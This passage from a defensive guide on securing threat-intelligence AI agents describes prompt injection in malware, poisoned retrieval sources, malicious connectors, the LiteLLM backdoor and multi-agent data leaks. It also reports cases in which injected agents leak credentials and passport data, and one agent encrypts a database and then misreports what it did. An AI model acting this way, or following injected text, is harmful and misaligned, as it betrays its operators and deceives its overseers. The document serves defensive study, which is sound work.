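A pipeline that expects the answer "malicious" or "harmless" and blocks only files the model calls malicious will let a file through after any refusal, crash or garbled reply. The forbidden text in the PyPI packages and in GuardBreaker could therefore get malware past such a pipeline without persuading the model that the file is harmless.

In Cloudflare's tests, two of the flagship models sometimes returned refusals or garbled text instead of a verdict when files contained a thousand or more added comments. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it compared detection at different comment levels. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a working pipeline still has to handle the files that produce them.

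The pipeline therefore needs a separate "not analysed" result for every run that ends without a complete answer, including refusals, crashes, timeouts and malformed replies. Runs in which the model received only part of the sample should get the same result, because the unread part could still be malicious. The pipeline should hold any file with this result and send it to a person.

The software around the model has to decide when a run is incomplete, because a false message may have misled the model. In the Gaslight case, the model might report that it stopped because the disk was full. The software can check the disk, and if there is plenty of space, the false explanation is a strong sign that the sample contains hostile text. The analyst should see that explanation along with the file. The software can also record how much of the sample it passed to the model, which would reveal when a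 repeated phrase had filled the context.

Attackers can exploit a policy of sending every incomplete run to a person. ESET warns that they could steer agents towards actions that need human review in order to cause delay. A team can reduce the number of reviews by removing the comments and trying again, or by using a second model, as long as it keeps a record of the first failure. It can also prioritise files that contain text addressed to an AI, since legitimate software rarely has a reason to include, for example, a request for weapons advice. A refusal alone is weaker evidence of malware, because a model may also refuse legitimate security work. In IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Talos says that defenders need a model that won't refuse in the middle of an incident. A team should find out beforehand which samples its model refuses, and have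 someone available who can analyse them without it.

### Tools that do not take the model's word

Socket noted of the PyPI packages that text aimed at a model has no effect on conventional tools. Static tools look for known code patterns or signs of encrypted content, and behavioural tools watch what a program does, so neither follows instructions written in a comment. To keep that advantage, a team has to run these tools on every sample, whatever the model concludes, and send their alerts directly to the human analyst. If the agent chooses which tools to run, or summarises their results before anyone else sees them, hostile text can influence the choice or the summary.

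Conventional tools are not enough alone, as VirusTotal's failure to detect Gaslight shows. The model may detect something they miss, so it makes sense to let it raise suspicion but not cancel another tool's alert. However, analysts will still have to handle some false alarms that the model could have cleared correctly.

Developers also have to decide how much of the sample's text the model should receive. Fetterman advises building the pipeline so that it always treats this text as evidence and never as an instruction. Tagging helps with that, but it did little against forged structure in Pandey and Bhujang's log tests, and Gaslight's fake markers are that kind of structure. SentinelLABS goes further and tells developers to be prepared to keep hostile content out of the model entirely.

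Cloudflare recommends removing comments from scripts, which is easy and takes little away from the analysis. Compiled programs are harder to clean, because the strings that might contain an instruction also contain server addresses, file paths and ransom notes, which a CTI team needs. Software can extract the addresses and paths by their format and pass only those to the AI analyst, along with a list of what the program did in the sandbox. An attacker can still choose a misleading file name, but has much less space to write a convincing story.

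The team should keep whatever it removes. Talos could connect the nine scripts that reused FRUITSHELL's comment only because the comment was still there to compare. For the program from the accounts laptop, the agent might receive the extracted addresses and the sandbox record, while the analyst gets the complete file with any text addressed to an AI highlighted.

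## False reports and poisoned knowledge bases

The domain that the accounts laptop contacted may be so new that only one page on the web discusses it. Suppose that page is a blog post that the attacker wrote a month before using the domain, posing as a security researcher. In it, the attacker claims that the domain delivers updates for a browser extension, that no antivirus engine flags it, and that alerts about it are false alarms. The example agent finds the post, cites it and closes the alert.

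This is knowledge poisoning, the planting of false documents for an agent to retrieve. The post contains false evidence but no instructions, so tagging it as untrusted data helps little, as with Canale's cover stories. The intruder had to write each of those stories into the victim's own logs, but an attacker who publishes a false document can mislead any agent that looks up the subject, without accessing the victim's systems.

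### From a public post to a partner's feed

A false report first has to reach the model. A retrieval system usually converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers that represent their content, then gives the model the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. This process doesn't check whether a document is true, so a false post about a domain can rank near the top for a question about that domain.

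The attacker doesn't need many documents either. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a test in a drone simulation that used the small model Llama 3.2. When about five of the 65 rules in the store were false, an average of 2.65 false rules reached the model at a time. The test didn't involve threat intelligence, but the retrieval worked in much the same way.

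An agent may read a blog post that falsely says a domain is harmless and repeat the claim in its assessment. If the team saves the assessment in its report store, the next search for the domain may return the team's own report saying that the domain is harmless, without the original blog post. The software can prevent this by attaching a provenance label to each claim, which records where the claim came from and how far the team trusts it. A single label on the whole assessment would only mark the assessment as internal.

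Some agents also have a long-term memory, a set of notes that the software saves in one session and loads in later ones. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt this memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later, with no visible anomaly at either point. Chu calls this a production incident but does not name a victim.

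There is firmer evidence that attackers can get false entries into memory. Chu cites an attack called MINJA, which had an injection success rate of 98.2% using only queries to the agent. However, a CTI agent normally takes queries only from analysts, so an outsider would have to inject entries through the documents it reads. Chu also found no benchmark for attacks that last across sessions, which makes it hard to estimate how often a poisoned memory leads to a wrong decision.

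A false claim can spread further when it labels something harmless as malicious. Suppose an attacker publishes a report that a payment company's address controls malware. The agent drafts an indicator for the address, the team shares it, and partners start blocking payments. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) lists false positives for recipients among the consequences of badly extracted indicators.

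For now, people do most of the work of preparing intelligence for sharing, so they have a chance to notice a false record. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners in five organisations, and only three used LLMs for this step. A team that automates it loses that check, and a false record is harder to retract once partners have imported it.

Shared sources were being poisoned before LLM agents existed. *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) describes a case, demonstrated by researchers at the security company McAfee, in which altered versions of a ransomware sample were uploaded to VirusTotal. Intrusion detection systems that relied on VirusTotal's data then classified the altered files as that ransomware.

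### Fakes that professionals believed

Ranade and colleagues also tested whether professionals could recognise fake threat intelligence. They trained GPT-2, a small and now very old OpenAI model, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports. They then had it continue the opening sentences of real texts. One continuation described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian.

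Ten security professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, each judged 56 texts, half of them fake. They accepted 220 of 280 fakes as true (79%) and 206 of 280 real texts (74%). Over all 560 ratings they were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. (The paper's text gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which contradicts its own table.)

The gap between 79% and 74% means very little with only ten participants. It is clearer that they believed about three-quarters of everything they read. They also couldn't look anything up under the study's rules, and a search would have exposed the APT41 error within seconds. So the study is good evidence that professionals can't recognise a fake from its style, but weak evidence that they would act on one at work.

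The fakes that participants caught tended to contain more language errors, which current models rarely make. According to a summary in *AuthRank* by Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), a later study, *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected*, found that people could not identify generated threat intelligence, whatever their background.

Ranade and colleagues then fed a fake text about the SolarWinds supply-chain attack into software that extracts facts from reports and stores them in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). The software recorded that the campaign had relied on users clicking an icon, and a query for campaigns that used this method then returned SolarWinds. An analyst who gets that answer doesn't see the odd sentence it came from, so they can't use the bad writing as a clue that the report is fake.

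Researchers have been slow to test agents against such material. A review of 74 studies, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), found that agentic systems had been evaluated only under benign conditions. The best evidence on how recent agents handle false documents comes from a related task.

### What the agent can check

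*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, June 2026) tested agents that solve security challenges and work out how to exploit software vulnerabilities. These agents draw on many of the same public sources as a CTI agent, but they do not write intelligence. The researchers built a store of 8,651 security write-ups and planted false ones in a copy of it. In other runs, they gave the false write-up directly to the agent.

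A typical false write-up read like a solver's own account, with invented measurements and a wrong claim about a component the agent could not inspect. Each took 30 to 60 minutes to write. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in the false write-up.

The researchers used 11 challenges and several models. When no competing source existed, every tested model followed the false write-up. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in nine of nine challenges, and Claude did so in all five it was run on. Some agents dismissed a real vulnerability, while others pursued one that did not exist or used a method that could not work. When other evidence was available, the results were mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted.

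Park and colleagues explain the pattern with their Verification Boundary, which sorts claims into three levels by what the agent could use to refute them. The last column of this table applies the idea to the example agent and is not from their paper.

| Level | What the agent can check the claim against | Result in the tests | A comparable false claim about the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: code-verifiable | Material it already has, such as source code | Agents almost always rejected it | The domain is ten years old, when the agent has the registration record. |
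| 2: knowledge-verifiable | Only what the model learned in training | Depended on the model | A famous malware family never contacts its controller at even intervals. |
| 3: runtime-dependent | Nothing within reach | All tested models accepted it | The domain delivers updates for a browser extension. |

The researchers then tested Opus 4.6 with false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. It rejected all three claims about well-documented vulnerabilities, such as Log4Shell. It accepted seven of the eight claims about vulnerabilities published after its training data ended. The eighth was about the database Redis. An earlier Claude model had accepted it, but Opus 4.6 had enough information about how Redis works to reject it.

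The perfect score at level 3 is weaker evidence than it appears because Park and colleagues assigned the levels partly by looking at which claims the agents had accepted. When a model rejects a level 3 claim, as with Redis, the claim moves to level 2 and the score stays perfect. They also don't report how many runs each percentage is based on. The boundary plausibly explains their results, but they have not yet tested whether it predicts new ones.

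A claim's level also depends on what evidence the agent can see. One false claim about the database SQLite fooled all three model families when nothing contradicted it, but failed in a full run where the agent found code that contradicted it. A CTI team can therefore help its agent by giving it more to check claims against. In the example, the agent could look up when the domain was registered and check whether the laptop has the browser extension installed. None of the agents in the study attempted such extra checks, so the team should build them into the workflow instead of relying on the model to start them.

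Park and colleagues tested two defences. The first was a prompt telling the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not. On five challenges, this cut acceptance of the false claim from 100% to roughly zero, but in those cases the agent could check the claim against the source code. Without such evidence, the agent learns only that the claim is unverified. The second defence was to retrieve several sources, which helped a lot when a correct one existed but little otherwise.

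Threat intelligence often falls into the second case, because a new domain or vulnerability may have only one source for days. A team could restrict the agent to established sources, but the agent would then have the least information about the newest threats. Park and colleagues suggest treating a plan as provisional if it depends heavily on one uncheckable claim, and looking for more evidence or asking a person before acting on it. That seems right for the example agent too, although it will send many genuine first reports to the analyst.

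### Reports that someone has altered

An attacker can also alter a genuine report before the agent reads it, for instance through a compromised feed. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, October 2026) tested this on 31 threat reports. The task was to label each report with the methods it describes, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour.

The researchers used a model to produce three altered versions of the reports. One contained false statements in an analyst's voice, another passages from unrelated reports, and the third reworded the real evidence to make it harder to recognise. The first two were meant to add wrong labels, so the table shows their effect on precision, the share of the system's labels that are correct. The rewording was meant to hide correct labels, so the table shows its effect on recall, the share of correct labels the system finds.

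| System | Precision, original | Precision, false statements | Precision, unrelated passages | Recall, original | Recall, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.1% | 28.4% | 28.6% | 51.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.5% | 26.6% | 27.8% | 56.1% | 51.1% |
| One fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini | 60.5% | 54.3% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| ARBITRA | 72.2% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 63.5% | 54.5% |

ARBITRA combines three small OpenAI models that the researchers fine-tuned for the task. Each reads the whole report and proposes labels. The system accepts any label that all three propose. For each remaining label, the models write arguments for and against it, citing the report, and another model scores the arguments. Software combines these scores into a value between 0 and 1 and accepts the label if the value is at least 0.5.

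About two-thirds of GPT-5.5's labels were wrong before anyone altered the reports, so most of its errors were not caused by an attack. Jin and Shin emphasise that ARBITRA lost 7.0% of its precision on average across the three alterations, half of GPT-5.5's 14.0%. But the single fine-tuned model in the table lost only 7.5%, so most of ARBITRA's added resistance to altered reports probably comes from fine-tuning, although the argument stage gives much better labels overall. Rewording remains a weakness, as it reduced ARBITRA's recall by a larger proportion than GPT-5.5's.

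The system also skips the argument when all three models agree, so a false statement that misleads them all gets no further scrutiny. When the models do argue, they check only whether the report supports the label, so a report that is false throughout, with consistent evidence, would probably pass.

Even an honest report can contain planted evidence. Jin and Shin cite Olympic Destroyer, malware used in a 2018 operation. Its makers built it to resemble the Lazarus Group's work, but researchers now attribute it to another group, Sandworm. An early report could have described the resemblance accurately and still led readers to the wrong attacker.

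### Scoring the source

Jia and colleagues propose judging a document by how much other documents support it. They argue that a new threat may be impossible to verify from its description, and that attackers can easily copy the style of a real report. Their scoring method, AuthRank, adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

Threat reports often don't cite each other, so AuthRank infers the links. A model (Gemma 2 27B in their tests) compares pairs of documents on similar topics. If the newer one continues the discussion in the older one, AuthRank treats this as a citation and gives it a strength between 0 and 1. It then calculates a score for each document:

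score(d) = (1 − β) / n + β × Σ [ score(j) × w(j, d) / W(j) ]

Here n is the number of documents, and the sum runs over every document j that cites d. The strength of j's citation of d is w(j, d), and the total strength of all j's citations is W(j). Each document therefore divides its score among the documents it cites. The damping factor β, set to 0.85, controls how much of the score comes from citations. The rest is a small equal share for every document.

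Take a store with four documents. Reports B and C each cite report A and nothing else, and nobody cites the poisoned document P.

| Document | Cited by | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375 + 0.0375) | 0.10125 |
| B | Nobody | 0.15 / 4 | 0.0375 |
| C | Nobody | 0.15 / 4 | 0.0375 |
| P | Nobody | 0.15 / 4 | 0.0375 |

A scores 2.7 times as much as P. But B and C are genuine and score no better than the poison, and a genuine new report that nobody had cited yet would score no better either.

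AuthRank makes two adjustments for this. First, it reduces the scores of older documents. In the tests, the reduction was one percentage point a month after an initial grace period. Second, it adds author credibility, the average score of the author's earlier documents. Suppose A's author, whose only earlier work is A, publishes a new report, N. With five documents in the store, the equal share falls to 0.03 and A's citation score to 0.081. N then gets 0.03 + 0.081 = 0.111, while P, whose author has no record, stays at 0.03. (This ignores age and treats a missing record as zero, a case the formula leaves undefined.) Finally, the software rescales the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

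During retrieval, the software first finds twice as many relevant passages as it needs, then keeps the half with the higher AuthRank scores. Selecting for relevance first keeps famous but irrelevant documents out of the context. The model also receives the scores, with instructions to prefer high-scoring sources.

AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases on a standard set of general questions with planted false answers. That dataset doesn't include authors or dates, so the test covered only the citation part of the score.

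Jia and colleagues tested threat intelligence with about 300 excerpts and five queries about known groups, adding ten poisoned passages for each query. The model answered four of the five queries correctly. For example, when asked about Cozy Bear's affiliation, it answered Russia, based on a Wikipedia passage that scored 0.92. The highest-scoring poisoned passage, at 0.31, named China.

The query it could not answer was about the purpose of Scattered Spider, a criminal group that the planted passages described as a corporate security-testing team. Retrieval returned only poisoned passages, the best of which scored 0.22, and the model declined to give a conclusion. That is a good result in the circumstances, but it came from the model's caution about low scores rather than from the ranking, which had no genuine passages to promote.

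Jia and colleagues acknowledge that five queries are too few to give a success rate. The questions were also fairly easy. Many models can identify Cozy Bear as Russian without looking it up, and Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about well-documented vulnerabilities without any source scores. Two of the four correct answers relied on Wikipedia, which an attacker can edit.

In a separate example closer to the case of the laptop's domain, Jia and colleagues wrote a fictional blog post declaring a new domain harmless, as an attacker might before a campaign. Without AuthRank, the model relied on the post and called the domain benign. With AuthRank, it reported the domain's status as unknown because the relevant sources all had low scores. This is the right answer for the example agent as long as the software doesn't treat "unknown" as "harmless".

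All these tests assumed an attacker who does not adapt to the scoring, but adapting would not be hard. If the attacker in the four-document case publishes two more posts that build on P, the store has six documents, and A and P both score 0.0675. An attacker could also publish under a respected author's name. Even without these tactics, the linking model sometimes connected genuine and poisoned documents, largely because the poisoned ones also contained true statements.

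Jia and colleagues did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses a genuine new report, which matters because the first report is often the most valuable in threat intelligence. They suggest starting from a small set of verified authors, which would make it harder to build fake support. A CTI team could do a simple version of this by hand, since it already knows which partners and companies it trusts. A stranger who is the first to report a real attack would still get a low score, so the agent should pass such reports to an analyst instead of dropping them.

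## Connectors, software dependencies and leaks of restricted intelligence

The example agent reaches the SIEM, the reputation service, the registration database and the report store through connectors, and people outside the team probably wrote most of them. A bad connector can mislead the agent or steal the team's data. Lookups can leak intelligence even when the connector is sound, because they show whoever runs the queried service what the team is interested in.

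### What a connector adds

When the agent starts, each connector supplies a name and a plain-English description for every tool it offers. The agent's software copies these into the model's context to show which tools are available. A malicious connector can put an instruction in a description, and the model will receive it on every run, even if it never calls the tool. By contrast, an instruction planted in a log entry affects only the runs that include that entry.

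A connector is a program that holds the password or key for the service it connects to. If it runs on the agent's machine, it can usually read any file the agent can. Malicious code in the connector can use this access without involving the model.

A connector update can change both the descriptions and the code. Some setups fetch the newest version each time they start, so a team may be running one it has never reviewed. A supplier that hosts the connector on its own servers can change it without the team installing anything.

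TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, from the research arm of the security company Trend Micro, reports 2,259 MCP connectors with confirmed security issues, excluding those whose only fault was a lack of authentication. Of the 4,982 issues TrendAI counted, 880 gave access to arbitrary files and 476 allowed an attacker to run commands. It classed 185 as malicious, all of them prompt injection. Careless faults far outnumber malicious ones in this count, though a scan may find careless code more easily than a well-disguised instruction.

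### Approved tools that work for an attacker

In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Sean Park of Trend Micro uses the term return-to-tool for attacks in which injected text makes an agent use its approved tools against the people it works for. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes three laboratory demonstrations, all with agents connected to databases.

In the first, an agent answered support tickets stored in a PostgreSQL database. Its connector was advertised as read-only and enforced this by opening a read-only transaction before each query. But it accepted several commands in one query, so the first command could close that transaction and the next could change the database. TrendAI submitted a ticket written like an internal procedure. With two tool calls, the agent read the table of login tokens and keys and copied them into a comment that the customer could see. TrendAI does not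 name the model behind this agent.

Datadog Security Labs disclosed the flaw in August 2025. Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made software packages, still offered the vulnerable connector until TrendAI reported it in early 2026. By then it had been downloaded more than 100,000 times. (TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* gives the delay as over a year, but the dates in Part II put it at about six months.) Before agents, the flaw mattered little because no employee would type such an odd query by accident.

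Trend Micro had found a similar mistake in Anthropic's sample connector for SQLite, another database. According to *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it in May 2025. Anthropic replied that an archived demonstration was out of scope, and planned no patch. The reply is understandable because Anthropic had always labelled the code as unsuitable for production, but it does not help developers who use the copies.

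In TrendAI's second demonstration, a hostile ticket led a ticket-sorting agent to encrypt every customer's email address with the database's own encryption function. The agent then reported only that it had set the ticket's priority. The attack needed no flaw in the connector, because the agent's job required permission to write to the database. TrendAI showed this with GPT-4o and repeated it with five other models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all six dating from 2024 or 2025. The ticket's text went through seven versions before it worked reliably, and TrendAI gives no success rate.

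In the third, hidden text in a passport image made an agent copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's own record, where the attacker could view them. TrendAI tried 200 variants of the text on each of 13 models. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked something at least once, though this is an easy threshold to reach with 200 attempts per model.

An attacker could reach the example agent the same way, using a log entry instead of the ticket. If the report store's connector can write as well as search, injected text might make the agent alter old reports. TrendAI advises checking a connector's limits in its source code instead of trusting the documentation. Search-only credentials would add protection, because the store would reject a write even if the connector allowed it.

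### A backdoor in a shared library

Connectors depend on third-party libraries, which can become malicious even if the connector's own code doesn't change. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded to PyPI two altered versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs use models from many providers through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner the project used in its release process. The attackers did not change the public source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

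Both versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. The first did this only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component. The second, uploaded 13 minutes later, ran whenever Python started, including during installation.

An MCP connector led to the attack's discovery. FutureSearch, the AI company that first reported the attack to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that a connector running in the code editor Cursor depended on LiteLLM and pulled in the malicious version six minutes after it was uploaded. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and an engineer investigated with the help of Claude Code. Without the bug, the theft would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

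Accounts of the scale of the LiteLLM compromise differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours 32 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. The two counts imply similar rates, roughly 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute, so the disagreement is mostly about when PyPI blocked the files. PyPI should be the more reliable source on that, since it did the blocking. Whichever duration is right, a team checking its own machines should use a long window. LiteLLM's advice covers installations up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. Neither download figure is a count of victims, since one build server may download a package many times.

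FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a bad version. A team can protect its own agent with a lock file, which specifies the exact version and hash of every package the software installs. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that ignores recent releases, such as those less than three days old. Three days would have been more than enough to avoid the bad LiteLLM versions, but a team that uses a cooldown needs another way to get urgent security fixes.

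The model played no part in this attack. If the malware had run on the example agent's machine, it could have stolen the keys to the SIEM and the report store without adding unusual text to the context or making an unusual tool call.

### Connectors for MISP and OpenCTI

MISP and OpenCTI are open-source platforms for storing and sharing threat intelligence, and developers have written several MCP connectors for each. As of early October 2026, none of these connectors appears to have an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This may only be because few researchers have examined them, and their documentation gives some reasons for caution.

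misp-workbench's *MCP Server* describes a connector to a MISP-style database that requires no login by default. Anyone who can reach it over the network can search the team's intelligence and attach new reports to it. The documentation does tell operators to turn logins on if the connector is publicly reachable, but an intruder already inside the network could use it too.

Glama, a directory of connectors, lists an OpenCTI connector with a read-only setting and a tool for sending raw queries to the platform. The flawed PostgreSQL connector had the same two features, so a team should test whether the OpenCTI connector's setting blocks changes sent as raw queries. A MISP connector in the same directory does not delete, publish or untag anything until the user approves.

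The platforms themselves have documented flaws, and an agent may be able to reach some of them. OSV's *CVE-2026-35211* describes how any logged-in OpenCTI user with access to its knowledge base could extract data through a search filter. An agent's account would normally have that access, so injected text could in principle have made an agent exploit the flaw, much as the support ticket did in TrendAI's first case. OpenCTI's developers have since fixed it.

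Two flaws in MISP could have weakened its sharing restrictions. According to Secualive's *CVE-2026-56424*, users with limited rights could remove tags from another organisation's reports. MISP stores TLP labels as tags, so these users could probably have removed a report's sharing label. The second flaw, CVE-2026-88915, let users bypass some checks on tags and sharing groups when they created an event from a template. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists it with a September 2026 date.

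### Lookups and uploads that others can see

An intruder who learns of an investigation can move to new servers, delete evidence or speed up the attack. The example agent could alert the intruder while doing exactly what the team asked.

| Action | Who may learn of it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the domain in a reputation service | The company that runs the service | This customer is interested in the domain. |
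| Resolve the domain to an address | Whoever runs the domain's name server, quite possibly the attacker | Somebody is asking about the domain now. |
| Open a link from a phishing email | The attacker | The visitor's address and, if the link is unique, which email it came from. |
| Search a public scanner for a file's hash | The company that runs the scanner | This customer has probably seen the file. |
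| Upload the file to a public scanner | The scanner's other users, who may include the attacker | The whole file, with any names or documents inside it. |

An attacker who made a file for a single victim can search a public scanner for its hash. A match means the victim or someone helping them has found the file. Researchers also benefit from this openness, as Check Point did with Skynet. Uploading malware that has already reached thousands of people reveals little. The agent can't always distinguish targeted malware from widespread malware, so it should search by hash first and leave uploads and visits to an analyst.

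A lookup can also violate the sharing restrictions on a report. If an address appears only in a partner's TLP:AMBER+STRICT report, sending it to a reputation service passes part of that report to an outside company. misp-workbench gives the model a tool for checking indicators through services such as VirusTotal, and its documentation doesn't mention checking the indicator's label first.

An outside company may run the model, in which case it receives everything in the context. Glama's *MISP MCP SERVER* describes a connector whose sample requests to Claude include a search for TLP:RED events. TLP does not settle whether a model provider under contract counts as one of the individual recipients allowed by TLP:RED. A team can ask the source, or reserve such reports for a model it runs on its own machines. Stored traces need the same care because they contain copies of what the model received.

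Attackers can also use injected text to steal data through lookups. If the text makes the agent put part of a report into a web address and request it from the attacker's server, the attacker receives that part in an ordinary web request. The example agent has no email tool, but any tool that contacts an address chosen by the model can send data out, unless the network limits where it can connect.

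### Leaks between cooperating agents

Some teams divide a job between several agents, so that the one reading restricted data has no means of sending it anywhere. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) shows how hostile text can get around this. In the test system, an orchestrator agent assigned tasks to one agent that searched a staff database and another that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the user had permission to, so an attacker without permission could not simply ask for the numbers.

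The attacker instead placed text in the public table's department field. When a user with permission asked a harmless question about a colleague, the database agent read that text, fetched the numbers and gave them to the orchestrator with an instruction to send them on. The orchestrator passed them to the email agent, which sent them to the attacker.

The researchers wrote ten hostile texts, each in two versions, one with the private table's name and one without. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes, and ran every combination ten times, making 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. The table gives the expected number of user questions per leak, with the range across the three databases.

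| Model (all from 2025) | Attacker knows the table's name | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, no leaks in the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

The o4-mini result is based on a single leak in 3,000 runs. Sonnet 4 leaked nothing in this setup, but data leaked in two modified versions of the system. In the first, Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, and one leak was expected every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the hostile text before passing it on, which hid the text's purpose from the orchestrator. The second had no email agent, and the hostile text contained instructions to copy the private data into the public table. Sonnet 4 sometimes did this itself, about once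 in 78 questions with the smallest database.

Naik and colleagues warn that a company of 100 people could lose data within five days if one question in 500 causes a leak. This assumes that everyone has access to the private data and asks one question a day, and that every question brings up the hostile record. A real company would probably have longer. Users might also have noticed that something was wrong, because GPT-4.1 answered only 62% to 78% of the harmless questions correctly when the hostile text was present, compared with at least 92% in normal conditions.

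A CTI team could easily build a similar system, with one agent reading restricted reports and another sending STIX records to partners. The software would have to check whether each record may leave the organisation, which requires the right sharing label. Checking only the analyst's access would not prevent a leak, because the analyst is allowed to read the reports.

### The label on a merged report

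For the accounts laptop, the example agent found two earlier reports about the domain and drafted a STIX indicator labelled TLP:GREEN. One report is a public blog post, labelled TLP:CLEAR, that names the malware family. In the other, shared under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, a partner bank reports that the same group used the domain against the bank's payroll staff and also controls the malware from a second address, 198.51.100.20.

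The agent combines these facts into one paragraph in the indicator's description, so a reader can no longer tell which facts are restricted. If the team shares the record as TLP:GREEN, a whole community receives information that the bank allowed only within the team's organisation.

The merged record must carry TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Sharing the bank's part more widely would need the bank's permission, so the strictest label among the sources has to apply to the whole. The team can still use the record internally, for example to block both addresses. (Merging two TLP:RED reports is harder, because only a person who received both may read the result.)

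To warn its partners, the team can ask the bank for permission or write a second record from the blog post and its own logs. The agent should write that record in a new run that never receives the bank's report. Deleting the second address from the merged version is not enough, because the bank's report might also have raised the agent's confidence from medium to high. Partners who see "high" next to a thin public source could guess that the team has private evidence.

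The software around the model should set the output's label, since the model could omit it and injected text could change it. The simplest method is to record the label of every document that enters the context and give the output the strictest one. This will restrict too much, because a single AMBER+STRICT report affects everything the agent writes afterwards in that run, including sentences that don't draw on it. A team could instead label each claim by its source, and STIX allows labels on individual fields. But the software would then depend on the model to identify each claim's source correctly, so an analyst should approve any label looser than the strictest one.

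## Limiting what the agent can reach and do

Tagging, filters and other prompt-level defences reduce the chance that hostile text will mislead a model, but some of it will still get through. The team therefore has to set up the agent so that a misled model can do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict version of this principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

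Only limits outside the model can meet that standard. A prompt that tells the example agent never to alter old reports works only if the model follows it, and hostile text may cause the model not to. If the agent's account has no permission to alter reports, the store will reject any attempt to do so, whatever the model has read.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. For the example agent, this is probably a lookup that sends private data to an outside company, or an alert that the agent closes without anyone checking. It is not a wrong firewall block, because an analyst has to approve each block.

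### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, all at once. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft. The vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the route used to send data out. A team that connects its own tools has to find and block those routes itself.

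Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change stored data or settings, or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties must not run without a person approving its actions or some other reliable check. The last property is broader than Willison's, which covers only sending data out. When TrendAI's hostile ticket made an agent encrypt customers' email addresses, no data left the database, so the attack falls under Meta's rule but not under the trifecta.

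The first version of the example agent breaks both rules. It reads text that attackers wrote, it can search the SIEM and the report store, and it sends queries to outside services. The analyst approves the firewall block, but the agent runs the lookups without approval.

A CTI agent has to read untrusted input, so the team has to restrict one of the other two properties. Meta describes an agent for each option. A web research agent can contact any site, but runs in a clean browser with no private data. A travel assistant can read a customer's private details, but a person confirms every booking. It can also open only URLs that come from trusted sources, not ones it composed. The second approach suits the example agent, because its lookups need only the address and the domain in the alert.

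Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session, as long as the change is one-way. The example agent could finish its outside lookups, lose network access for the rest of the run, and only then open the report store. Hostile text could still influence the agent, but the agent could not send the private reports out. It also could not look up a new address it found in them.

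Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in the agent's answer. This is a large gap for threat intelligence, where the agent's main job is to produce that answer. An agent could follow the rule and still report that an intruder's domain is harmless.

### Identities and short-lived keys

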